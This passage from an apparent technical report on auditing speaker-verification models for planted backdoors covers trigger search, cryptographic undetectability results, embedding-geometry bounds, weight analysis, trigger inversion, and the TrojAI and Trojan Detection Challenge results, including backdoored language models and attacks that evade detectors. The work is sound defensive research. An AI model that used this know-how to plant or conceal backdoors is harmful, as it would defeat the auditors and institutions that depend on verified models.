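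The value of a clean result therefore depends on the size of the trigger space, the set of sounds from which the supplier could have chosen the trigger. Suppose an auditor begins with a 5% suspicion that a model has a backdoor. If the only plausible trigger were a single tone, a clean sweep would reduce the suspicion almost to zero. If it were a one-in-a-million voice, 10,000 clean voices would reduce it only to 4.95%. The auditor should report which families of triggers the test covered and how finely, because readers can't judge a clean result from the total number of probes alone.

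### What a phone line rules out

The supplier's choice of trigger is also limited. Unless the attacker can feed a file straight into the model, the trigger has to pass through a microphone, and perhaps also a loudspeaker, a room and a telephone network. A traditional phone line removes ultrasonic triggers. Speech compression discards details that listeners hardly notice, which are the details a subtle trigger would have to alter. An auditor can sweep the telephone band in 50-hertz steps with only 63 tones.

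Even when the trigger is a person's natural voice, noise, echo or a telephone line can weaken it. In *You Are the Trigger*, the backdoor in Whisper-medium responded to 90.2% of the target's clean recordings, 83.5% with a moderate echo, 81.4% with added noise and 53.2% when limited to the telephone band. The telephone figure is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the backdoor must have worked nearly every time in one run and almost never in another. A trigger prepared for telephone audio can still work, as the one in *MASTERKEY* did.

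A standard formula from information theory gives a rough idea of how many different triggers could survive. The maximum rate, in bits per second, at which a noisy channel can carry distinguishable signals is:

$$C=B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

*B* is the range of frequencies the channel carries, about 3,100 hertz for a phone line, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Guo and colleagues assumed a signal about four times as powerful as the noise, which gives roughly 7,200 bits per second, or 21,500 bits in three seconds. Compression reduces this a great deal, but even if only 1% remained, the line could still carry about 2<sup>215</sup> different sounds, far too many to search.

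Because a usable trigger has to survive distortion in the audio channel, a probe can succeed without copying the trigger exactly. The channel also rules out entire families of triggers, but only for the channel the auditor expects the model to be used with. A model tested for a call centre needs a new test if the bank later builds it into a phone app, where the audio is much less restricted.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

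The search figures above assume that the auditor picks sounds blindly. Choosing each sound based on the model's earlier answers may not help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for any method of training a two-class classifier, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored version that agrees with the clean one on every input an auditor could find by querying it. The backdoor lets its owner reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing that input slightly.

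The theorem covers every "efficient" algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

An auditor with access to the weights still cannot find an input on which the two versions differ. But this theorem does not guarantee that the mechanism is hidden, so the auditor may notice that the model contains something unexplained, which might be reason enough to reject it.

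Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it possible for two restricted designs, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks. Both have a single hidden layer with randomly chosen weights, unlike a modern speaker model. The proofs assume that certain problems in geometry and statistics are infeasible to solve. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a Fourier version built with ordinary numerical software. It reports no detectable difference from clean models but does not reproduce the hardness proof.

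A backdoor can be undetectable without being very useful. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the Fourier version gives its maker no real advantage, because someone without the secret can fool the model even more effectively with an efficient attack.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to more practical models: pre-trained image classifiers with many layers, including a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones, where 0 is no better than guessing.

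That proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has had random noise added. An auditor with the original weights would at least see that they had changed. The backdoored classifiers also lost up to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer might notice.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a result that at least partly favours the auditor. It shows that a supplier who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot make the rule that defines the trigger infeasible to reconstruct. Anyone with the weights and as many labelled examples as the supplier used can learn the same rule.

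Kaneko tested this on four language models, with triggers defined by a secret rule about a sequence of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one position, the models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on labelled examples recovered it about equally well. When it depended on all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing. A very complicated rule therefore seems hard to plant by poisoning, but a supplier who wants a single recording as the trigger only needs the network to memorise it. Kaneko's theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger, not detecting the backdoor. An auditor vetting a new model has no labelled examples of the trigger, although a bank that had recorded a series of fraudulent calls might.

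### Why every detector needs assumptions

Even without cryptography, no detector can work against every possible backdoor. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who replace part of the training data and then train normally. They gave the detector all the training data and complete knowledge of what clean data look like, which is far more than a buyer would have. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible data items, every detector does no better than chance for some combination of clean data and backdoor.

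With a finite but large number of possible items, |𝒳|, a detector that never exceeds an error rate α needs a training set of at least roughly this size:

$$N\gtrsim\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

Here β is the largest overlap allowed between clean and poisoned data, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. There are about 10<sup>19,266</sup> possible one-second recordings at telephone quality. With β at 0.1 and an error rate of 5%, the training set would need more than 10<sup>9,600</sup> recordings.

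This is a worst case over all kinds of data and all attacks. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can work in particular situations if they assume something about the attacker.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a more concrete reason why assumptions are necessary: a trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data. When the researchers pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, the resulting classifier became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Sometimes a trigger exists without any tampering. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a tennis ball already works as a trigger for its own class. The clean ECAPA-TDNN model that accepted *MASTERKEY*'s trigger for most speakers is a similar case in speech.

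Defences assume something about the trigger, such as that it is small or that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that violates it. Testing a model with candidate sounds likewise assumes that the trigger is one of the types of sound tested. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. An attacker can violate this assumption by using a weaker trigger, but the attack would then be less effective. However, their method needs the training data, which the buyer of a finished model usually lacks.

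### From classifiers to embeddings

Most of these theorems concern classifiers, but a speaker model outputs an embedding. A complete verification system is a classifier, since it either accepts or rejects. If the supplier delivers the whole system, including a network that compares the two voices, Goldwasser and colleagues' query theorem applies fairly directly. The owner of the backdoor could slightly alter a rejected recording so that the system accepts it, and the auditor could not find such a recording by sending queries.

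The theorem assumes the input reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. A loudspeaker, a room and speech compression change nearly every number in a recording. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a variant that tolerates limited changes, so distortion is not a guaranteed defence, but tolerating the changes made by a phone call is much harder.

Bogdanov and colleagues give the result closest to embedding models. In their construction, the trainer can take any input and produce a very different one with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. The weights are statistically so close to those of an honestly trained model that even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have little chance of telling the two apart.

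Applied to speech, this would let an attacker turn a customer's recording into a different sound with nearly the same embedding. The attacker would need that customer's recording first, so this would not provide a single voice that matches every customer. The theorem also requires whole-number inputs within a fixed range, a first layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Digital audio can meet the input condition, but networks such as ECAPA-TDNN train their first layer.

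A buyer who obtains only an embedding model and compares voices by cosine similarity has some protection even if the auditor never finds the trigger. As the earlier calculation showed, one sound can match everyone in a large group only if the average similarity between their voices exceeds roughly the square of the threshold. The auditor can measure that average with ordinary speech. If it is 0.1 on a large panel and the threshold is 0.7, no sound, including a hidden trigger, can match everyone on the panel.

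A supplier could still get around this limit in the ways described earlier, and the protection weakens quickly as the threshold falls. At a low enough threshold, the supplier could add a trigger that matched most customers without changing how the model represents ordinary voices.

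## Examining the weights and embeddings

An auditor who has the weights can measure how the model arranges speaker embeddings, compare its weights with those of known clean and backdoored models, and use the model's calculations to guide a search for the trigger instead of guessing one sound at a time. No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a speaker model with a universal identity. The evidence for them comes mostly from image and text models, and from geometry that applies to any system using cosine scores.

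### How crowded the speakers are

The easiest check needs only ordinary speech from the panel of test speakers. The auditor computes each person's embedding, scales it to length 1 and averages the results. The average similarity between different people can then be calculated from the length of this mean embedding, using the formula derived earlier. For 300 people and a mean embedding of length 0.3, the average similarity is about 0.09. This is far below the roughly 0.49 needed for a trigger to match everyone at a threshold of 0.7.

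The average can miss a trigger that matches only half the customers. A second calculation limits how many people any one sound could match. Suppose a sound has the embedding *u*, also of length 1. Square its score against each person on the panel and average the squares. Let λ be the largest average that any direction of *u* can produce. If the people on the panel have the embeddings *v*₁ to *vₙ*, λ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix:

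$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_iv_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Standard software finds it almost instantly. If the sound passes as a share *c* of the panel, each of those scores exceeds the threshold *T*, so together they contribute more than *cT*² to the average. It follows that:

$$c<\frac{\lambda}{T^2}$$

Unlike any list of test sounds, this limit covers every possible sound, including those nobody has thought to try. The table shows how the limit depends on the threshold for a model with λ = 0.12.

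| Threshold | Average similarity needed to match everyone | Largest share of the panel one sound could match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 24% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0.16 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | No limit |

Suppose a supplier wants a trigger that matches 90% of people. At a threshold of 0.7, the supplier has to raise λ from the clean model's 0.12 to at least 0.44, which an auditor would notice. At a threshold of 0.25, λ has to be only 0.06, which the clean model already exceeds. The supplier doesn't have to move the speakers' embeddings closer together, so the auditor may see no change.

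Published results suggest that the check would have caught at least one attack. In the experiment that enrolled 921 people, Guo and colleagues also tried smaller sets of poisoned data. The last column of the table shows the earlier formula applied to each result.

| People in the poisoned data | Speakers matched, out of 921 | Trigger's average score | Minimum average similarity between speakers |
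|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 245 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 862 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 921 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 921 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

In a clean model of the same type, a new speaker's similarity to the closest of 100 speakers averaged about 0.5, so the average similarity between different speakers must have been lower. Even the least successful attack in the table therefore left speakers more similar to one another than they were in the clean model.

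However, a clean model can also be crowded. The master voices of Marras and colleagues matched 69.5% of women in the clean VGGVox model at a threshold of about 0.86. If those were cosine scores, λ must have been at least 0.51 among women. The threshold is so high because the crowding makes strangers' voices score highly against one another. A high λ alone shows that a universal identity is possible, not that somebody planted one, so the auditor should compare λ/*T*² between the suspect model and reference models of similar accuracy, again at thresholds that give the same false accept rate.

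A supplier can get around this limit, like the earlier condition, by using several triggers or a separate scoring network. If each of Zhai and colleagues' 20 tones had to match 5% of customers at a threshold of 0.7, λ would need to be only about 0.025, which could easily be normal. The limit is also weaker for systems that keep several recordings of each customer and use the best match. A group of customers missing from the panel could also be more crowded than the rest.

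The mean embedding can also help the auditor choose which sounds to examine. Guo and colleagues propose a "sniper" defence that looks for training recordings with embeddings very close to the mean of the whole dataset. In a test with 2,500 ordinary recordings and 50 copies of the trigger, it picked out all 50 copies and no ordinary recordings. A buyer seldom has the training data but can rank any collection of sounds in the same way. A tone or voice that the suspect model places unusually close to the mean is worth testing fully against the panel.

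### Comparing the weights with those of known models

Training a backdoor into a network changes its weights, and the changes may follow a pattern. In weight analysis, the auditor tries to learn this pattern by collecting clean and backdoored models, describing each by a list of numbers and training a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Competing teams wrote detectors, and the organisers scored them on models with planted backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several forms of weight analysis. The simplest gives a classifier the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer, the spread of the weights, and the layer's singular values, which describe its structure.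 The classifier doesn't have to run the suspect model, so it needs no speech or guess about the trigger.

Another team ranked every individual weight by how well it separated clean from backdoored models, and kept the best 1,000. Before ranking them, the team often subtracted the weights of a reference model to show what later training had changed. This subtraction would suit a speaker model that its supplier had adapted from a public one, such as SpeechBrain's.

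If the supplier trained the model from scratch, the auditor has to account for the order of the neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, moves many weights to new positions without changing what the network computes. Two clean models can therefore look very different when compared weight by weight. The team avoided this problem by sorting the weights in each layer by size.

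Sorting improved detection for some models and worsened it for others. TrojAI measured detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a small image network trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For a larger network adapted from a public model, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because the models' neurons were already in the same order and sorting discarded useful information about their positions. An auditor should therefore find out how the supplier trained the model before choosing a method.

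A trained classifier can check a new model in seconds or minutes, but building one may take a lot of computing. The TrojAI training sets for the weight-ranking method contained between 120 and 288 models. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier method that needed 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models. It gives 48 hours as the time to create one backdoored image model of the kind it studied. At that rate, a single machine would need more than 11 years to make 2,048 of them one after another.

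Small networks may need far fewer examples. On networks that recognise pictures of clothing, the sorting method reached an AUC above 0.95 with 20 training models. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 when the test models had a different trigger from the training models. Speaker models are larger and harder to train, but an auditor could save time by adapting public ones, as Guo and colleagues did to make their 53 poisoned models.

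The classifier's accuracy also depends on the size of the model under test. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models when the teams had reference sets to learn from, and that its accuracy fell as models grew. A backdoor in a large network doing a simple task can consist of tiny changes spread among many spare weights, while a small network doing a difficult task has fewer spare weights, so the changes have to be larger. Part of the drop in accuracy may have a different cause, because larger models also give the classifier more features to consider and so require more training examples.

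Checking the final layer's weights, which can help detect backdoors in image classifiers, is of little use for speaker verification models. A team at the University of California, San Diego found that a trigger that works on any image tends to leave unusually large positive weights in that layer, in the row for the attacker's chosen class. Speaker verification developers usually discard the layer before delivering the model, and a universal identity has no single chosen class.

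Even a good classifier gives the auditor only a probability that the model has a backdoor, not a trigger to play to the supplier. The supplier can reply that the weights are unusual for some innocent reason. A supplier who knows the method can also adjust the weights to avoid detection. Weight analysis is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine further than for settling a dispute.

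### Working backwards to the trigger

In trigger inversion, the auditor tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the auditor picks one of the model's classes and searches for a small patch that makes the model assign every test picture to that class. Each step of the search adjusts the patch using gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The auditor repeats this for every class. If a supplier has planted a patch for one class, the search will usually find a much smaller patch for that class than for the others.

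Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew larger. The table shows the highest AUC they list for each approach in seven rounds. The teams and their methods varied from round to round, so small differences mean little.

| Type of model and date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Several text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
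| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

The two object detection rounds help explain why inversion did better overall. The first round used two network designs and a single dataset, so a classifier could learn what clean weights looked like. The second mixed several datasets and designs, and weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75. Inversion hardly changed, because it tests what each model does instead of comparing it with the others. Auditing speaker models is more like the second round, since suppliers use many designs and sets of recordings.

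Inversion needs more computation for each model. Earlier methods took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detection model because they had to consider many combinations of objects, classes and positions. The winning team in the second of these rounds cut the time to a few hundred seconds by trying many combinations briefly and continuing only with the promising ones.

In the language model round, one winning detector, BAIT, looked for the backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. The planted backdoors made a model produce a fixed sentence, so BAIT tried each word in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty. It averaged an AUC of 0.98 over 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for the trigger and the sentence together. The geometry check on a speaker model similarly looks for a position in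 the embedding space from which one sound could match many people, without first finding the sound.

None of the rounds in the final report's results covered speech, and the programme's findings suggest that the methods would need considerable work before an auditor could use them on speaker models. The organisers ran each detector from three image classification rounds on models from the other two, and many that had done well in their own round did badly elsewhere. One team's later detectors transferred better, and a detector for game-playing agents had an AUC of 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment. Transfer is therefore possible, but a detector's score in one field is poor evidence of how it would do in another.

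Inversion also works better on some triggers than others. It usually assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. According to Reese and colleagues, gradient searches succeed partly because a backdoored model's output changes slowly around the trigger, so inputs close to the trigger still guide the search towards it. An attack called GRASP changes this behaviour and evades gradient-based detectors.

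A supplier who wants a trigger to work over the telephone may find it harder to evade the search, because a backdoor that tolerates distortion is a larger target. A backdoor built with the cryptographic methods of Goldwasser and colleagues would defeat any efficient search, but the limit from the geometry check would still apply.

### Searching without classes

A speaker embedding model has no list of classes for the auditor to go through. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoor detection for such models as little studied. Its method uses two models to check each other while they are in use.

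An auditor could attach a classifier to the embedding model and scan the combined model, but the result would depend on which classes the auditor chose. Feng and colleagues tried this with a backdoored image encoder, a network that turns pictures into embeddings. The attacker had chosen a picture of the digit one as the target. Two established scanners found the backdoor when the attached classifier recognised digits. Both missed it when the classifier recognised traffic signs or everyday objects, because neither set of classes included the digit one.

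The detector DECREE examines the encoder directly. It searches for a patch that gives all images nearly the same embedding, with an average similarity above 0.99, and shrinks that patch as far as it can. If the final patch covers less than 10% of the image, DECREE reports a backdoor. A clean encoder needs a much larger patch because its embeddings don't easily move to any single point.

The table shows the average similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures in one clean and one backdoored encoder. With the real trigger added, the backdoored encoder gave the pictures almost identical embeddings.

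| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE detected 330 of 333 encoders with backdoors and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. In a speed test, it took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. It also worked with images from a different dataset from the one used in training, which is encouraging for a buyer who cannot get the supplier's data. When Feng and colleagues designed a backdoor to evade DECREE, the patch grew to 14% of the image and DECREE missed the backdoor, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE also had trouble with triggers that alter the whole image and with some stealthier attacks.

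*UNICORN* (2023) extends inversion to a wider range of triggers and includes a test on a backdoored encoder. It searches for both patches and transformations of the input, so it can look for triggers such as a filter over the whole picture. A speech version might search for changes in pitch or loudness as well as added sounds. If it searched only for added sounds, it could easily miss the triggers of Cai and colleagues, which change a speaker's own voice.

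These methods would not find every universal identity. In the attacks that DECREE detects, adding the trigger to any picture moves the picture's embedding to one target. The equivalent in speech is a click that makes the model produce similar embeddings for everyone who plays it while speaking. DECREE's search might find such a click even if the resulting embedding matched no customer's. It could miss a universal identity that is a complete recording or one person's voice, because the attacker adds neither to other people's speech.

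For a universal identity, the auditor has to search for a sound that the system accepts as many different people. A simple count of acceptances gives gradients nothing to follow, because it stays the same until a score crosses the threshold. A smooth version avoids this problem:

$$C(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\,(s(f(x),v_j)-T)}}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the embedding of the sound *x*, and *s* is its similarity to the stored embedding *v<sub>j</sub>* of speaker *j*. If *k* is large, each term is close to 1 when the system accepts the sound as that speaker and close to 0 when it does not, so *C* is roughly the share of speakers that the sound matches. The auditor starts with a tone, a noise or a voice and changes it step by step to raise *C*. The same search works on a scoring network if the auditor replaces *s* with the network's score.

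Marras and colleagues made their master voices by raising the average similarity rather than a smooth count of matches. With cosine scores, this amounts to moving the sound towards the speakers' mean embedding, which can favour the wrong sound. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A sound that scores 0.6 against everyone matches nobody. Another that scores 0.8 against half the panel and 0.1 against the rest matches half the panel, but averages only 0.45. The second sound has the higher smooth count despite its lower average.

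What the search can find depends on where it starts and what it is allowed to change. A search that can alter every number in a recording may end with a faint noise that would be lost in a phone call. One that adjusts only the settings of a voice-cloning program will produce voices but not other sounds, such as clicks. Gradient searches can also settle on a mediocre result and miss a better one further away, so the auditor needs to try many starting sounds.

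To look for several triggers, the auditor can set aside the people the first sound matches and search again among the rest. Marras and colleagues used this idea to build sequences of master voices for systems that allow repeated attempts. The same approach might recover some of the tones that Zhai and colleagues used. The auditor should then count matches on a second panel not used in the search, because the sounds found will be fitted to the peculiarities of the first panel.

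The best sound the search finds gives a lower limit on the model's weakness, and the geometry check gives an upper limit. If the search finds a sound that matches 15% of the panel and λ/*T*² is 24%, the worst possible sound matches between 15% and 24% of the panel. A buyer who had decided to reject any model with a sound that matched at least 10% of people could reject this one without establishing whether anybody had planted the weakness.

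### Backdoor or natural weakness

Clean speaker models also have sounds that match many people, such as the master voices. TrojAI calls similar weaknesses in clean models "natural trojans". For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and inversion may find it just as easily.

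The programme's testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had classified as backdoored. Over the first 12 rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, fell into this group. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine of the rounds and between 1% and 3% in the other three. Taking a vote among several detectors would not have cleared these models, because the detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

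The testers also found that these models had often undergone more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In one round, half of them had learned from the same dataset, out of 11 available. Reese and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the training caused the errors, or that all of these models had a weakness an attacker could use. Even so, an auditor should choose reference models whose training resembles the suspect model's. If the supplier has hardened the suspect model against adversarial inputs, for instance, some of the reference models should be hardened in the same way.

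One TrojAI team developed a method called Ex-Ray to separate natural triggers from planted ones in classifiers. It compares the features involved in a suspected trigger with those that normally distinguish the two classes being confused. If a trigger makes the classifier label pictures of Alex as Brian merely by giving Alex something like Brian's nose, it is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of several scanners, but it needs a pair of classes to compare, and a sound that matches hundreds of enrolled people does not provide one.

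For a speaker model, the auditor has to judge how easily the search succeeds. DECREE measures this by the size of the patch. For sounds, the auditor can run the search on every model from the same starting sounds and for the same number of steps, then compare how many people the best result matches and how many starts lead to a good result. Suppose the best sound matches between 20% and 40% of people in the reference models, and only a few starts get that far. If most starts in the suspect model lead to sounds that match 90%, the model probably has an unusually large target, as a backdoor that tolerates distortion would create.

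Judging a smaller difference requires many reference models. If a clean suspect model is comparable to *r* independent reference models, it has a 1/(*r* + 1) chance of producing the highest result. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 17% with five reference models, and reducing it to 5% would take 19. Copies of the same public model would count only once. An auditor is unlikely to find 19 independently trained speaker models of similar design and accuracy, and may have to train some.

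## Measuring the audit on models with planted backdoors

Nobody has measured how often these methods find a universal identity in a modern speaker model, so an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or the method is weak. Trying the method on models already known to be clean or backdoored would show how well it works.

ASVspoof's organisers do something similar when they score detectors on attacks that were not in the training data. In an audit, the detector is the auditor's method and the unseen attack is the backdoor. For an equivalent test, organisers would plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean and see whether the method can tell them apart. Playing a secret list of sounds to a suspect model is not equivalent, because it treats the model as the detector.

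| | ASVspoof | Test of an audit method |
|---|---|---|
| Item to classify | A recording | A whole speaker model |
| Correct answer | Genuine or fake | Clean or backdoored |
| Kept from developers | Labels and some attacks | Labels and some kinds of trigger |
| Subject of the score | The detector | The audit method |

### How TrojAI ran its tests

TrojAI is the largest test of this kind. IARPA's programme overview, *TrojAI*, describes a user who receives a finished model and wants to check it before deploying it. A bank buying a speaker model is in the same position. Reese and colleagues report that the organisers created 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

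In most rounds, the organisers published a set of training models and withheld a test set and a holdout set. The image classification round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models and 288 models in each withheld set. Later rounds had far fewer training models. For the language model round of October 2024, the organisers released 11 models and tested detectors on 136.

The organisers planted most backdoors by altering part of the training data. They tried to prevent detectors from succeeding for the wrong reasons. A badly trained network makes consistent mistakes that can look like a backdoor, so they made all the models as accurate as they could and hardened them against adversarial inputs. Where a trigger was supposed to affect only one class of image, they often added it to other classes with the correct labels, so that the network would learn the intended rule. They trained models from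 scratch when they could, because comparing an adapted model with its public original makes a backdoor much easier to spot.

Teams uploaded their software in a container, a file that includes everything a program needs to run. NIST ran it on the withheld models, using isolated machines without internet access, and returned the scores. Teams could submit about twice a day. They did not receive the models, because they could have examined them by hand and the programme's goal was automated tools. The drawback was that research software often needs its author's help when it crashes, so NIST also provided a small practice server.

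The choice of metric affected what teams worked on. At first, the main metric was cross-entropy. If a detector assigns probability *p* to a model having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln *p* when the model has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. Always answering 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.69, and the early target was half that. A detector that assigns 0.99 to a clean model gets a penalty of 4.6, while one that assigns 0.9 gets only 2.3, though both wrongly classify the model as backdoored. Teams therefore spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and cutting off the extremes.

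The organisers later switched to the AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. This works for comparing research methods, but an auditor usually has one model and needs a yes-or-no answer. A detector could rank every backdoored model above every clean one and still flag the clean ones too, if its threshold were too low. A test for auditors should fix the threshold beforehand and report the share of backdoored models missed and the share of clean models flagged.

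### What the detectors had learned

To check for overfitting, Reese and colleagues compared each detector's scores on the published training models and the withheld models from the February 2021 round. Detectors often did better on the training models. Three early entries from one team did very well on the training models and poorly on the rest. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on both withheld sets (test and holdout), and it passed the round. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so teams had apparently not used their repeated submissions to learn the test answers.

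Many detectors transferred badly between the image rounds, so testing them on withheld models from the same round was not enough to show how they would do elsewhere. Some of one team's December 2020 entries also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February 2021 models. Its February entries transferred better, doing well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones, perhaps because the team had by then seen more kinds of model.

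The way the organisers planted backdoors could also make them easier to find. In the language model round of April 2024, the triggers were fixed phrases that the models had seen many times during poisoning. A backdoored model given the word "mercury" would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". This probably contributed to the perfect AUC in that round. A supplier who planted a trigger differently might not leave such a clue.

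The organisers also tested detectors mostly on strong backdoors, because they excluded models in which the trigger worked too rarely. Newer tests also exclude weak backdoors. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) used 288 models, 216 of them with backdoors, and kept a backdoored model only if its accuracy score was above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 with the trigger.

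Reese and colleagues went back to some of the excluded models to measure the effect of leaving them out. In a question-answering round, where weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, below the required 0.75, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. But in the April 2024 language model round, four detectors had separated the official models perfectly, and the worst of them did little better than guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors. An audit benchmark should therefore include weak backdoors. A trigger that matches only 20% of customers is still useful to an attacker, who can keep trying different customers' names and would need about five attempts on average.

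### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference used a similar design with smaller networks. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a detection track with 3,000 image classifiers, divided equally between training, validation and test sets. Half had backdoors, triggered by either a small patch or a faint pattern over the whole image. The organisers made the backdoored networks from clean ones and kept them similar to the originals, which made them harder for existing detectors to find.

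| Test | Best established detector | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Naming the class the trigger leads to (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger patch (overlap with the true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: detecting a backdoor (AUC) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Another track asked teams to plant backdoors that were harder to detect, and the organisers used one of its leading methods for the final round. The established detectors did worse in that round than on the earlier networks, but two teams separated the clean and backdoored networks perfectly. A backdoor that defeats today's detectors may therefore be easy for a new one to detect. The low scores for locating the patch also matter for an audit, because a method can correctly flag a backdoored model without giving the auditor a trigger that demonstrates the backdoor.

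The near-perfect detection scores are a less reliable guide to how well detection would work on a supplier's model. The training set covered the same four image collections and the same two types of trigger as the test set, so teams had to recognise familiar kinds of backdoor in new networks. Most of the winning entries also used different methods for different collections or network designs. A supplier's model would not come with hundreds of labelled examples made in the same way.

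### A benchmark for speaker models

Reese and colleagues list audio and speech among the gaps that TrojAI left. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, has lessons for anyone building a speech benchmark. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and the newest of the five most common test attacks dated from 2021. Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. When the reviewers ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection, only one stopped the attacks without ruining the model's accuracy. They recommend variety in a test over numbers. D-vector models trained on TIMIT are the speech equivalent of the tiny images, and a benchmark made only of those would be weak evidence about a current product.

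The following plan uses all three trigger scopes throughout, but keeps some of every other ingredient out of development:

| Ingredient | Available for development | Used in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Network designs | D-vector, ResNet-34, ECAPA-TDNN | A newer design, such as ReDimNet2+, as well as the others |
| Training speech | One group of speakers | Other speakers, from a different collection |
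| Clean models | Matched to the backdoored ones | New models, matched in the same way |
| Trigger scopes | All three | All three |
| Trigger families | Tones, clicks, synthetic voices | Prosody changes, room echo, phase changes |

The clean models in a benchmark need as much care as the backdoored ones. In *MASTERKEY*, when models were trained with a second objective, based on identifying the speaker, poisoning raised the equal error rate in all six designs. ECAPA-TDNN's rose from 5.56% to 12.4%. Ranking the six clean and six poisoned models by equal error rate alone gives an AUC of 0.83. An audit method that only measured accuracy would therefore score well on a benchmark built from these models, without looking for a backdoor.

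Some of that increase may come from the extra training that only the poisoned models received, rather than from the backdoor. The benchmark's organisers should give the clean models the same extra training on clean recordings, then select both groups so that their error rates overlap. They should also include clean models that an audit might wrongly flag, such as one whose supplier innocently added clicks and tones to the training speech as background noise.

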